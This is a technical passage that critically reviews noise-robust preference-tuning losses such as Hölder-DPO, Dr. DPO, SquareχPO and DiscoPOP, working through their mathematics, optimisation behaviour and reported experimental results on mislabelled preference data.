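Minimising the DPO loss amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the observed labels and the model's predictions. This divergence scores a label by the log of its probability, log σ(m), so raising the probability from 0.1% to 1% improves the score by 2.3, as much as raising it from 10% to 100%. Training therefore still favours fitting labels the model finds implausible. Hölder-DPO instead uses the density power divergence, which scores a label by σ(m)^γ. At γ = 2, the increase from 0.1% to 1% improves this score by 0.0001, and the increase from 10% to 100% improves it by 0.99.

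The full objective is

−(1 + γ) E[σ(m)^γ] + γ ∫ σ(m)^(1+γ),

where E is the average over observed pairs. The integral runs over all possible training examples and stops the model from raising every probability at once.

The paper assumes that a share 1 − ε of the pairs comes from a clean distribution and a share ε, below one half, from a distribution of flipped pairs. Unlike uniform noise, this allows flips to be more common on some kinds of pair than on others. However, it also requires a "tail" assumption that, under the true model, the average of σ(m)^γ over flipped pairs is close to zero. This assumption is reasonable for pairs with a clear answer. If careful judges prefer one response 95% of the time, a flipped label has a probability of 5% under the true model, so at γ = 2 its σ(m)^γ is 0.0025. If they prefer it only 60% of the time, the value is 0.16, more than half the average of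 0.28 for clean labels on the same pair.

The main theorem concerns the influence function. The part that depends on the flipped pair is proportional to

σ(m)^γ σ(−m) × the gradient of the margin.

As m becomes very negative, σ(−m) tends to 1 and σ(m)^γ to 0, so the label's influence vanishes if the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities is bounded. According to the abstract, a redescending method yields identical parameters even under severe noise, which is a much stronger claim than the theorem. Only labels to which the model already assigns very low probability lose their influence. A flipped label keeps most of its influence when the model gives both responses a similar probability of being preferred.

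### The loss in the code

The integral is intractable, so the code replaces it with another average over the observed pairs. With s = σ(m), the loss on one pair becomes

f(m) = −(1 + γ)s^γ + γs^(1+γ),

and its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ)s^γ(1 − s)². The last factor is squared, whereas in the theorem it is not. The weight still vanishes at very negative margins, but the approximation changes where the loss has its minimum.

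At γ = 1, the loss is s² − 2s, which equals (1 − s)² − 1. This is the Savage loss minus a constant, so the model's best prediction is the true share of labels.

At γ = 2, the paper's default, the loss is −3s² + 2s³. Since s² + (1 − s)² = 1 − 2s(1 − s) and s³ + (1 − s)³ = 1 − 3s(1 − s), adding the losses at m and −m gives

−3 + 6s(1 − s) + 2 − 6s(1 − s) = −1.

The default loss is therefore symmetric. It has the same protection against uniform random label flips as the sigmoid loss. Neither loss preserves preference strength.

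This symmetry comes from the approximation. Because s = σ(m) is the probability of one of two labels, the code could have used the sum s^(1+γ) + (1 − s)^(1+γ) instead of the integral. The loss would then be proper for every γ, and at both γ = 1 and γ = 2 it would be the Savage loss, apart from scale and a constant. The paper lists its coarse approximation as a limitation, but at the default setting the approximation turns a proper loss into a symmetric one, which should help against randomly flipped labels.

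For other values of γ below 2, the best margin when a share p of labels favours one response is log(p/(1 − p))/(2 − γ). This margin grows without limit as γ approaches 2, much as it does in Li and Bradic's family of boosting losses when k approaches 1. When γ is above 2, the formula gives a negative margin, where the expected loss has a peak instead of a minimum. With 80% of labels in favour and γ = 6, the peak is at −0.35. If training on other pairs pushes the margin below that point, training on this pair lowers it further, even though 80% of its labels are correct.

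The approximation also changes the limit as γ approaches zero. In that limit, the density power divergence becomes the KL divergence, which would recover DPO. But the coded loss, rescaled, approaches the logistic loss minus the sigmoid loss, whose optimal margin is half of DPO's.

A symmetric loss whose gradient fades this fast also corrects mistakes slowly. If gradient descent acts directly on one margin, raising it from −5 to 0 takes about 1,940 units of time under the default loss, compared with 158 under the sigmoid loss and 6 under the logistic loss.

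### Earlier methods that redescend

According to the Hölder-DPO abstract, no existing alignment method redescends. The theorem behind this claim covers five methods, DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. It leaves out the Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues applied to preference tuning in 2024, and the sigmoid loss in SymPO, which appeared in the same year as Hölder-DPO. Both losses redescend because their gradient weights, 2σ(m)σ(−m)² and σ(m)σ(−m), vanish at very negative margins. ROPO is consistent with the claim because its weight levels off above zero.

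The claim is also wrong about one of the five. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for Distributionally Robustifying DPO. Its loss is

−β′ log E[σ(m)^(1/β′)],

where β′ is a second parameter, separate from DPO's β. Differentiating the logarithm divides by the average inside it, so each pair has a gradient weight of

σ(m)^(1/β′) σ(−m) / E[σ(m)^(1/β′)].

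The denominator is the same for every pair, and correctly labelled pairs keep it well above zero. As one pair's margin becomes very negative, its numerator tends to zero, so Dr. DPO redescends for any finite β′. At β′ = 1/γ, the numerator equals the factor in Hölder-DPO's theorem.

The appendix of *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* nevertheless reports a non-zero limit. Its proof starts with a denominator averaged over the whole contaminated dataset, as above, but the theorem's formula averages over flipped pairs only. If all flipped pairs become implausible together, this second denominator shrinks as fast as the numerator, and the average ratio tends to 1. With the correct denominator, averaged over the whole dataset, the limit is zero.

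At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO has the same minimisers over a full dataset as SymPO with the symmetric sigmoid loss. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, minimising −log E[σ(m)] is the same as maximising E[σ(m)], which is the same as minimising the average sigmoid loss. At larger values of β′, the best margin is finite and equals log(p/(1 − p)) × β′/(β′ − 1).

The table gives each loss's gradient weight at three margins, as a share of its weight at a margin of zero. The last column gives the best margin when 80% of labels agree.

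| Loss | m = −1 | m = −3 | m = −5 | Best margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 146% | 191% | 199% | 1.39 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 107% | 59% | 23% | 2.77 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1; sigmoid | 79% | 18% | 2.7% | no limit |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 1; Savage | 115% | 34% | 5.3% | 1.39 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 62% | 3.3% | 0.07% | no limit |

### Dr. DPO in practice

Wu and colleagues derive Dr. DPO by letting the weights on the training pairs move a limited KL distance from equal weighting. The weights in their formula maximise the average log-likelihood, so they favour pairs that the model already gets right, although Wu and colleagues describe the result as optimising for the worst case. DPO-PRO instead chooses the label probabilities that maximise the loss. In a two-pair example, Wu and colleagues give a clean pair a log-likelihood of −0.1 and a flipped pair −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, their DPO gradients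 are multiplied by about 2 and 0, respectively. At the default of 1, the multipliers would be 1.42 and 0.58.

The average in Dr. DPO's loss is usually taken over one training batch instead of the whole dataset. If the batch contains a single pair, the logarithm cancels the power and the loss is plain DPO. Suppose 40% of labels are flipped, and the model favours the better response by a margin of 5 on every pair. With averages over the full dataset and β′ = 1, a flipped pair produces as large a gradient as a correct one. With batches of four, its gradient is about seven times as large on average, mainly because a few batches contain only flipped pairs. Under DPO, it is 148 times as large. The Hölder-DPO experiments on dialogue used batches of four and accumulated gradients over eight of them, so the Dr. DPO baseline was at a disadvantage if it took its average within each batch of four.

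Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs whose labelled winner had the higher implicit reward. They also asked GPT-4 to compare the model's responses with the dataset's preferred ones.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | 20% | 40% | Win rate, 0% flipped | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 54.4% | 49.0% |
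| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 53.5% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 56.7% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO was 2.6 points more accurate than DPO with no added label flips and 3.6 points more accurate with 40% of labels flipped, so most of its lead does not come from resisting the added flips. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead on the original data to errors already in the labels. The win rates are harder to interpret, because Dr. DPO's win rate rose by five points when 40% of the training labels were flipped. Kim and colleagues used Dr. DPO as a baseline on UltraFeedback and found it within a point of DPO at every noise level.

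### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Hölder-DPO's estimate of the flip rate rests on a scaling argument. If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the remaining data look like the clean distribution multiplied by 1 − ε. The paper therefore multiplies the model's probabilities by an extra parameter ξ, finds the ξ that minimises the divergence, and takes 1 − ξ as the flip rate. With the integral again replaced by an average, the formula always gives a ξ of at least 1, which would mean no flipped labels at all. The paper corrects this by multiplying by the average of σ(m). The final estimate is

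ε̂ = 1 − E[σ(m)] · E[σ(m)^γ] / E[σ(m)^(1+γ)].

This estimate is exact if the model gives every correct label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. But the formula measures how much the probabilities vary across the dataset, and they can vary for reasons other than flipped labels. Suppose no labels are flipped, careful judges split 80–20 on every pair, and the model's predictions match that split. At γ = 2, the formula gives an estimate of 14% wrong labels. Suppose instead that every label is right, but the model gives half of them a probability of 95% and the other half 60%. The estimate is 9% at γ = 2 and 18% at γ = 8.

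To find the bad labels, the method sorts the pairs by σ(m) and flags the fraction ε̂ with the lowest values. As with ROPO's filter, sorting a given model's pairs by the DPO loss would give the same order. Any preference-tuned model can therefore rank its training pairs this way, and anyone can put its probabilities into the formula for ε̂, although the paper presents the ability to find bad labels as unique to Hölder-DPO.

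### Experiments with Hölder-DPO

The first test was similar to that of Chowdhury and colleagues, using IMDb film reviews and a sentiment classifier to supply the true reward. The researchers trained GPT-2 Large for three epochs and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every flip rate. The other methods levelled off early in training, while Hölder-DPO continued to improve.

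The table shows the effect of γ with 40% of labels flipped. Precision is the share of flagged pairs whose labels were flipped. The last column shows the share of all flipped pairs that the method flagged, which can be calculated from the estimate and the precision.

| γ | Average reward | Estimated flip rate | Precision | Flipped pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Savage) | 0.898 | 25.0% | 64.3% | 40% |
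| 2 (default) | 0.942 | 23.7% | 92.9% | 55% |
| 4 | 0.945 | 30.8% | 89.0% | 69% |
| 6 | 0.956 | 41.2% | 83.3% | 86% |
| 8 | 0.947 | 43.8% | 78.6% | 86% |

The symmetric loss at γ = 2 did better than the Savage loss at γ = 1, as theory predicts for uniform flips. Higher values of γ did slightly better again, despite the peak in their expected loss. The estimated flip rate is less reliable. At the default setting, it was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then levelled off, reaching only 24% when the true rate was 40%. Removing the flagged pairs at that true rate would leave about 23% of the remaining labels wrong. At γ = 6, about 10% would be wrong, but choosing that setting requires already knowing the flip rate.

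The ranking of methods also seems to depend on the training set-up. With 40% of labels flipped, rDPO scored below Hölder-DPO's 0.942 here, although it had reached 0.99 in Chowdhury and colleagues' test, where shorter training gave it less chance to memorise wrong labels.

The second test used Golden HH, a version of Anthropic's dialogue data in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses. The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Phi-2 (2.8 billion parameters). Hölder-DPO had the highest win rate with both, and with Phi-2 it was the only method to beat the GPT-4 responses more than half the time. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but its list of models names GPT-4.1 nano, a much smaller model. Hölder-DPO also estimated the flip rates and detected flipped labels nearly perfectly. Flipped labels are unusually easy to detect in this dataset, because a model that learns to recognise GPT-4's style can spot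 them without judging the quality of either response.

The third test used OASST1, a set of conversations in 35 languages, with 40% of labels flipped. NeMo-12B had a win rate of 64.7% with Hölder-DPO, 62.0% with Dr. DPO, 60.2% with DPO and 59.9% with rDPO. Ministral-8B's win rates were 63.1%, 60.6%, 58.0% and 57.4%, respectively. Dr. DPO, which the paper classes as not redescending, achieved about 40–50% of Hölder-DPO's gain over DPO.

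### Cleaning Anthropic's data

Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of the labels in the original Anthropic data are wrong, which is close to Wang and colleagues' figure. This estimate is rough. It could be too low, since the same setting gave about 24% on film reviews when the true rate was 40%. Comparisons where neither response is clearly better would make it too high.

Removing the flagged pairs improved the win rate of every method. DPO and Dr. DPO trained on the cleaned data both beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. If this holds more widely, a redescending loss may be more useful for finding bad labels than for training the final model. A first model trained with that loss can flag the suspect pairs, and a second can be trained on the rest with a convex loss. The gradient of the convex loss stays large on correctly labeled pairs that the second model gets wrong, so it can still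 learn from them. It cannot learn from correctly labeled pairs that the filter removed.

The paper's two examples of removed pairs suggest this risk is real. In one, the user asks how to take an illegal drug, and in the other, where to hide a camera or tracker among someone's belongings. Both responses to each prompt offer help, and the annotator preferred the less informative one. The paper counts these labels as flipped because the other response is more helpful. But Anthropic's dataset covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and an annotator judging harm would be right to prefer the less helpful response. The filter may therefore have removed correct labels for more cautious responses, which resemble the rare refusals that a redescending loss is likely to discount.

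### SquareχPO

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, reach a redescending loss by a different route, with guarantees for policies of any form. They start from χPO, a variant of DPO that adds a second penalty, the χ² divergence, to the KL penalty. This changes the margin. With u = π/π_ref for each response, DPO uses log u, and χPO uses u + log u:

m = β[(u_w + log u_w) − (u_l + log u_l)].

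The extra term makes the margin grow much faster when a response becomes far more probable than it was under the reference. If the winner becomes 148 times as probable and the loser's probability does not change, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.5 in DPO and 15.2 in χPO. A policy can therefore reach a given margin while staying closer to the reference.

SquareχPO replaces χPO's logistic loss with the squared difference between σ(m) and the label. If m is the margin in favour of the labelled winner, the label is 1 and the loss is (1 − σ(m))², which is the Savage loss. Zhou and colleagues believe they are the first to use this squared error, also called the Brier score, for alignment, but they also list the Savage loss among those that Tang and colleagues had already proposed. SquareχPO's novelty therefore lies in the χPO margin and the proofs.

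They also correct for labels that someone has flipped on purpose to protect annotators' privacy. In randomised response, each annotator's label is reversed with a known probability ε before anyone else sees it. At ε = 25%, an observed label is at most three times as likely under one true answer as under the other, so it reveals little about any one person. To undo the average effect, SquareχPO codes labels as +1 and −1 and multiplies them by c = 1/(1 − 2ε). Up to scale and a constant, the loss becomes

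(1 − σ(m))² + (c − 1)σ(−m).

This is the Savage loss plus a multiple of the sigmoid loss. The multiple is 0.67 at ε = 20% and 4 at 40%, so the loss becomes closer to symmetric as the noise increases. Applying rDPO's correction to the Savage loss instead of the logistic loss gives exactly the same result. The loss recovers the clean preference probability if the flip rate is known, as rDPO does, but it is also bounded, and its gradient weight vanishes on labels that strongly conflict with the model's predictions.

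### What SquareχPO guarantees

The guarantees cover both privacy noise and corruption. In Zhou and colleagues' model of corruption, each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution, which can differ from pair to pair. With n pairs and |Π| candidate policies, the trained policy's average reward falls short of any chosen comparison policy's by at most a constant times

A × [c √(log(|Π|/ζ)/n) + √α],

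except with probability ζ. This holds if the corruption happens before the privacy step. If it happens afterwards, √α becomes √(cα), because the correction then multiplies corrupted labels by c as well. At ε = 40%, that makes the corruption term 2.2 times as large. The algorithm does not need to know which came first.

The factor A is e^(2R) · (V/R) · √C. R is the largest possible reward, and V, which is at least R, limits the size of the margins. C measures how far the comparison policy's responses are from those the reference model usually produces. The data needs to cover only the comparison policy well, whereas bounds for DPO require it to cover every policy that training might consider. The proof also assumes that the ideal policy under the combined penalty is among the candidates and that training finds the best candidate.

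The first term shrinks as 1/√n even for neural policies, for which the corresponding rDPO bound never reaches zero. Privacy noise multiplies the required number of pairs by c², the same factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)² as for rDPO. Zhou and colleagues' rate of n^(−1/4) for rDPO with linear models is compatible with Chowdhury and colleagues' √(d/n) because the two bounds use different comparison policies. Chowdhury and colleagues' bound has a factor of 1/β and measures the gap to the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. Measuring the gap to an unpenalised policy adds a term proportional to β, and the β that balances the two terms gives a rate of n^(−1/4).

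The corruption term is large and does not shrink with more data. Even with R = 1 and perfect coverage, A is at least e², or about 7.4. If the unspecified constant is ignored, the bound exceeds the whole range of rewards once α is above about 2%, so it is not useful for datasets in which 10–25% of labels are wrong for unknown reasons. Zhou and colleagues expect that a better proof could replace √α with α. However, the algorithm can correct for uniform flips at a known rate by treating them as privacy noise.

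The exponential in A is another drawback of a flat loss. The squared error controls mistakes in the predicted probability σ(m), but the guarantee concerns rewards. Converting probability error into reward error means dividing by the slope of σ, which is roughly e^(−2R) at a margin of 2R. SquareχPO also clips margins at ±2R, mainly to tighten the bound, so a pair beyond that limit has no gradient.

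A second version of the algorithm protects prompts and responses as well as labels. A trusted party holds the original data and must release a policy that would have been almost as likely if any one example had been different. This requirement directly limits the influence of a single comparison, and a bounded loss makes it easy to meet. Changing one example alters the total squared loss by at most 4, but could alter the total logistic loss by any amount. The algorithm draws a policy at random, with probability proportional to exp(−τ × total loss/8), where a smaller τ means stronger privacy. The bound is the same as before, except that 1 + 1/√τ replaces c. Sampling from all possible language models in this way is not practical, and Zhou and colleagues present the result as a theoretical benchmark.

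The analysis of SquareχPO also covers preferences that don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out cycles in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Without a reward to maximise, the aim is a policy that no other policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons. An iterative version of SquareχPO first fits the preference probabilities by least squares, then improves the policy against its own earlier responses. Privacy noise and sample size affect this bound much as they affect the first, but the corruption term also grows with the number of candidate policies, as √(α log |Π|).

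## Whether training reaches the good minimum

Zhou and colleagues' guarantees for SquareχPO assume that training finds the best policy available. Gradient descent can do this with a convex loss and a linear reward, because any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. With a bounded loss, it can settle in a local minimum or nearly stall where the loss is flat. The outcome depends largely on where training starts.

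### Every margin starts at zero

In DPO-style training, every margin starts at zero, so the gradient of the average loss is initially

f′(0) × the average gradient of the margin.

At the first training step, the loss function affects the gradient only through f′(0), which is the same for every pair. The first step of gradient descent on the full dataset therefore has the same direction under the logistic, sigmoid, Savage and ramp losses. None of them can give wrong labels less weight at this point, because the model does not yet favour either response. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* proves a similar result for classifiers. Where all classes have equal scores, the unhinged loss is the linear approximation to both cross-entropy and a broad group of symmetric losses.

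The losses begin to differ once the margins spread out, and β determines how soon that happens. The ramp loss is flat below a margin of −1. A pair reaches that margin when its two log-ratios differ by 1 at β = 1, by 10 at β = 0.1 and by 100 at β = 0.01. The sigmoid loss's gradient weight falls to a tenth of its peak at a margin of about ±3.6, which is a log-ratio difference of about 36 at β = 0.1.

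If β is small, pairs may never reach the flat parts of a bounded loss in a short training run, and the loss then behaves much like the unhinged loss throughout. If β is large, pairs reach the flat parts after a few updates, before the model has learned enough to tell wrong labels from right ones.

### Ten comparisons

Consider a model with a single parameter θ, which starts at zero. It learns from nine correctly labelled comparisons, each with a margin of θ, and one mislabelled comparison with a margin of −10θ. The factor of 10 is there because the two responses in the mislabelled pair differ ten times as much in the feature that θ weights. Any positive θ orders all ten pairs correctly.

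The total logistic loss is 9 log(1 + e^(−θ)) + log(1 + e^(10θ)). At θ = 0, every pair has a gradient weight of ½, so the nine correct labels push θ up with a force of 4.5 and the wrong label pushes it down with a force of 5. Gradient descent lowers θ until it reaches the minimum near −0.018, where the model orders all ten pairs wrongly.

The total sigmoid loss is 9σ(−θ) + σ(10θ). As θ grows, the loss from the nine correct comparisons approaches 0 and the loss from the mislabelled one approaches 1, so the total approaches its lower limit of 1. But at θ = 0, the correct comparisons push θ up with a force of 2.25 and the mislabelled one pushes it down with a force of 2.5, so θ again moves the wrong way and stops near −0.066.

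| θ | Total logistic loss | Total sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11.82 | 6.58 |
| −0.066 | 6.957 | 4.989 (local minimum) |
| −0.018 | 6.927 (minimum) | 4.996 |
| 0 (start) | 6.931 | 5.000 |
| 0.066 | 7.023 | 5.011 (top of the hill) |
| 1 | 12.82 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 50.06 | 1.06 |

The sigmoid loss has a much better global minimum than the logistic loss, but this helps only if training reaches it. If θ starts anywhere above about 0.066, gradient descent on the sigmoid loss increases θ indefinitely and orders every pair correctly. Changing β does not help training reach the minimum, because it only rescales θ.

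The hill between the start and the good region is only 0.011 high, so random variation between updates might carry θ over it. If each update uses one comparison and the learning rate is 0.3, a single correct label moves θ from 0 to 0.075, just past the top. An update on the mislabelled comparison would then move θ back to about −0.58.

The result also depends on the size of the mislabelled pair's gradient. If that pair's margin is −8θ instead of −10θ, the first step moves θ in the right direction under both losses. The logistic loss then has its minimum at about θ = 0.027, which orders the pairs correctly but with tiny margins. Under the sigmoid loss, θ keeps growing because the mislabelled pair's gradient shrinks faster than those of the correct pairs. A bounded loss can therefore help only if training starts in the right direction.

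In the original example, the wrong label outweighs the others because its margin has a gradient ten times as large as theirs. Capping each pair's whole gradient would prevent this, but limiting the slope of the loss does not. With a cap of ½ under the logistic loss, the initial forces on θ are 4.5 up and 0.5 down, and θ settles at about 2.8.

### Remedies and what they can fix

A common remedy is a warm start: training with the logistic loss first, then switching to a bounded one. In the ten-comparison example, the logistic stage ends at θ = −0.018, and the sigmoid stage then moves θ to −0.066. A warm start works when the logistic loss already gets most pairs right, because the switch then reduces the influence of the remaining wrong labels. In DPO, the warm-started policy must not become the new reference model, because that would reset every margin to zero.

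Another option for the ramp loss is Ghosh and colleagues' procedure, which repeatedly replaces the second, subtracted hinge with a straight line and solves the resulting convex problem. The subtracted hinge is concave and never rises above that line, so the convex problem is an upper bound on the ramp loss, and solving it cannot increase that loss. But the procedure can still stop at a poor solution. On the ten comparisons, it starts from the minimum of the hinge loss, at θ = −0.1. The mislabelled pair's margin there is 1, well away from the flat region, so the line is level and the next round returns the same θ. If the procedure started from θ = 0.2, where the mislabelled pair's margin is −2, the line would cancel that pair's effect and the next round would move θ to 1 or more.

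Gradual tightening starts with a loss that is nearly straight over a wide range of margins and slowly narrows it into a bounded one. If the sigmoid loss starts ten times as wide as usual, θ settles at −0.66. Narrowing the loss to its normal width brings θ back to −0.066, which is still on the wrong side. The method depends on the early, nearly convex version having its minimum in the right region.

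Mixing in a convex term, as ROPO does, keeps some gradient on pairs with very negative margins. It also gives the good region a minimum at a finite value, about θ = 2.4 for ROPO's loss at α = 14. But gradient descent starting from zero still moves in the wrong direction and stops near θ = −0.055. The local maximum moves farther from zero, to θ = 0.091, so the good region is slightly harder to reach.

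These remedies mainly address flat gradients. When wrong labels dominate the first steps, training needs information from outside those labels. In this example, a short first stage on a few carefully checked comparisons would be enough, since it only has to raise θ past the hill.

### Slow fitting in image classifiers

Recent studies of image classifiers have measured how much flat gradients impair training, which is indirect evidence about preference tuning. A standard robust loss for these classifiers is the mean absolute error (MAE), one minus the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. With two classes, it is the sigmoid loss. The table gives test accuracy from *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, datasets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Cross-entropy is the many-class version of the logistic loss.

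| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | 40% wrong labels | CIFAR-100, clean | 40% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.5% | 69.7% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| MAE | 88.8% | 84.3% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| MAE and unhinged mixed | 92.6% | 88.2% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

MAE barely learned CIFAR-100 even with clean labels, probably largely because its gradient is so small at the start of training. An untrained classifier gives each of the 100 classes a probability p of about 1%. The gradient on the labelled class's score is p(1 − p) under MAE and 1 − p under cross-entropy, so MAE's starts out a hundred times smaller. In preference tuning, p starts at ½, so MAE's gradient is half as large as cross-entropy's. The failure on CIFAR-100 therefore exaggerates the risk for preference tuning, where the sigmoid loss has trained language models without obvious difficulty.

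The mixture in the last row remains symmetric, unlike ROPO's, because both of its parts are symmetric. For two classes, its gradient weight is

(1 − α)/2 + 2ασ(m)σ(−m),

so with α below 1 the weight never falls below (1 − α)/2. The gain over plain MAE may not come entirely from the mixing. The mixed and unhinged losses were also applied to scores rescaled to a fixed length, which the researchers needed because the unhinged loss has no lower limit.

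The learning-rate schedule also had a large effect. On CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent label noise, the unhinged loss reached 42.6% accuracy when the learning rate fell gradually throughout training. Keeping the rate constant until the last 5% of training raised this to 64.8%. Cross-entropy improved only from 45.5% to 49.1%, so the schedule changed which loss did better.

*Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports similar underfitting for normalised cross-entropy, which is symmetric because it divides the loss on the labelled class by the sum of the losses over all classes. On clean CIFAR-100 it reached 29.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for ordinary cross-entropy. Adding a multiple of MAE raised accuracy to 68.0%. The combined loss is still symmetric, so symmetry alone does not make a loss slow to fit.

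They also tested labels from crowd workers, about 40% of which were wrong. On these labels, BQF, one of two losses they propose, reached 59.8% and cross-entropy reached 49.7%, a gap of 10 points. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the gap was 25 points, so random flips made the robust loss look more than twice as beneficial.

Some newer losses automatically adjust the balance between speed and robustness. In *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025) add MAE to a term proportional to the cross-entropy raised to the power 1 − μ. The sum is cross-entropy plus MAE at μ = 0 and MAE plus a constant at μ = 1. With two classes and μ between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy term's gradient weight shrinks roughly as 1/|m|^μ when the margin m becomes very negative. At μ = 0.5, a pair at a margin of −20 keeps 37% of the weight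 this term gives it at zero, whereas under the sigmoid loss it keeps almost none.

Training adjusts μ along with the network's weights. In Kurucu and colleagues' loss, raising μ lowers the penalty on difficult examples but increases it on easy ones. This trade-off keeps μ from rising to 1, as it would if a flatter loss were always lower. According to their analysis, μ therefore settles higher on noisier data.

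### Ignoring hard examples

Other recent losses are designed to stop fitting hard examples, those whose labels the model gives a low probability. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) tests two of them. Piecewise-zero loss is cross-entropy set to zero when the probability p of the labelled class is below a cutoff c. Blurry loss is −p^γ log p, and its gradient pushes the model away from the label when p is below e^(−1/γ). If a preference model used Blurry loss with γ = 0.5, the gradient from any pair with a margin below −1.85 would push that margin lower, even if the pair's label were correct.

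Pellegrino and colleagues used these losses to find wrong labels and scored the results by F1, which combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels flipped, cross-entropy scored 0.712, an older compromise between cross-entropy and MAE scored 0.800, and Piecewise-zero loss scored 0.801. The 0.001 lead is uncertain because the researchers chose the best cutoff for each dataset and noise rate but used recommended settings for the older losses.

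In their experiments, piecewise-zero loss was much better at finding wrong labels after a one-epoch warm start with cross-entropy than without one. Longer warm starts reduced the benefit because they gave the network more time to fit wrong labels. Blurry loss worked best without a warm start.

Piecewise-zero loss probably needed a warm start because of its cutoff. The best cutoffs on CIFAR-100 were 1–2%, about the probability that an untrained classifier gives each class, so the loss would ignore many examples from the beginning. In preference tuning, both responses start with a probability of ½, so a cutoff of 2% would ignore nothing at first, and a warm start may matter less.

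Ignoring hard examples did not always help. With a second detection method, which tracks each example's margin throughout training, Piecewise-zero loss raised the F1 score from 0.745 to 0.882 when 10% of labels were wrong, but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.886 when 40% were wrong.

### When training continues past a good solution

Training can also reach a good solution and then leave it. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, studied forward correction, which uses known flip rates to convert the model's clean-label prediction into a noisy-label prediction. For two classes and uniform flips, this is the bounded likelihood loss that UDPO uses. The researchers gave the method the exact flip rates, so errors in estimating them could not explain a failure. Accuracy rose above that of uncorrected cross-entropy early in training, then fell back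 to the same level.

The corrected loss has the right minimum when each image has many labels, but these networks were trained on one label per image. If flips are uniform, a network that can memorise the data reaches the lowest training loss by giving every observed label a probability of 1, just as it would without the correction. Most preference datasets also have one label per pair. The shorter training runs common in preference tuning may end before the model memorises the labels, which would help explain why UDPO did well in Wang, Liu and colleagues' tests.

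Feng and colleagues found that as they increased the number of labels per CIFAR-10 image from one to ten, the corrected method's accuracy approached that of training on a perfectly chosen set of clean labels. Restricting the model also helped when noise was extreme. They froze a pretrained network, trained only a linear layer on top, and blended pairs of training images. With 90% of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, this raised accuracy from 10.2% to 44.1%. With 20% wrong, accuracy was 60.5%, below the 61.5% of ordinary forward correction.

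Hu and Ma observed a milder version of the problem in robust losses that don't require knowing the flip rate. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with two established losses rose quickly, then levelled off or fell under several kinds of noise.

### DiscoPOP

Researchers have also searched for preference losses automatically, and some of the results are non-convex. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 propose about 100 losses as computer code. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each one and gave GPT-4 the resulting benchmark score before it wrote the next. The loss they chose to highlight, DiscoPOP, is

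(1 − σ(m/τ)) log(1 + e^(−m)) + σ(m/τ) e^(−m), with τ = 0.05.

The DiscoPOP loss changes from the logistic loss at negative margins to the exponential loss at positive ones. The exponential loss is higher near zero, so the switch creates a bump, with a local minimum at a margin of −0.119 and a local maximum at 0.072. At a margin of zero, the slope is about +0.78, compared with −0.5 for DPO, so gradient descent on a single pair would initially lower its margin. The DiscoPOP paper's appendix lists the minimum and maximum as −2.37 and 1.44, which are the differences in log-ratios before multiplying by β = 0.05.

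Training usually gets past the bump because it is narrow. At β = 0.05, the log-ratios need to differ by only 1.44 to clear it, and updates on other pairs can easily cause a change of that size. At β = 0.01, the difference must be 7.2. When Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews at that setting, the model became stuck writing mostly negative ones. They suspect the pairs were caught in the local minimum, which would be the same failure as in the ten-comparison example. At β = 2.5 and above, the loss spiked and training collapsed.

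They also suggest that the dip might catch noisy labels. In the film review data, 1.35% of training pairs ended up between the local minimum and the local maximum. The two reviews in these pairs differed by an average of 0.98 in a sentiment classifier's score, compared with 3.9 for the other pairs. But a trained model should give small margins to similar responses under any loss.

The published averages for the remaining pairs appear to be switched, since they match the overall average of 3.86 only when swapped. With that correction, pairs below the dip differ by 1.14, almost as little as those inside it, so small differences are not unique to the dip. The researchers did not test the idea by flipping labels.

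DiscoPOP's overall advantage over DPO was small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, the model trained with DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4, and the model trained with DPO won 11.2%, with standard errors of about one point each. On summarisation, the two were about equal. The model trained with PADLL, another loss from the same search, won 14.1% on AlpacaEval. PADLL halves the logistic loss on pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label, which is a simple way to give those labels less weight.

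### An objective found on noisy data

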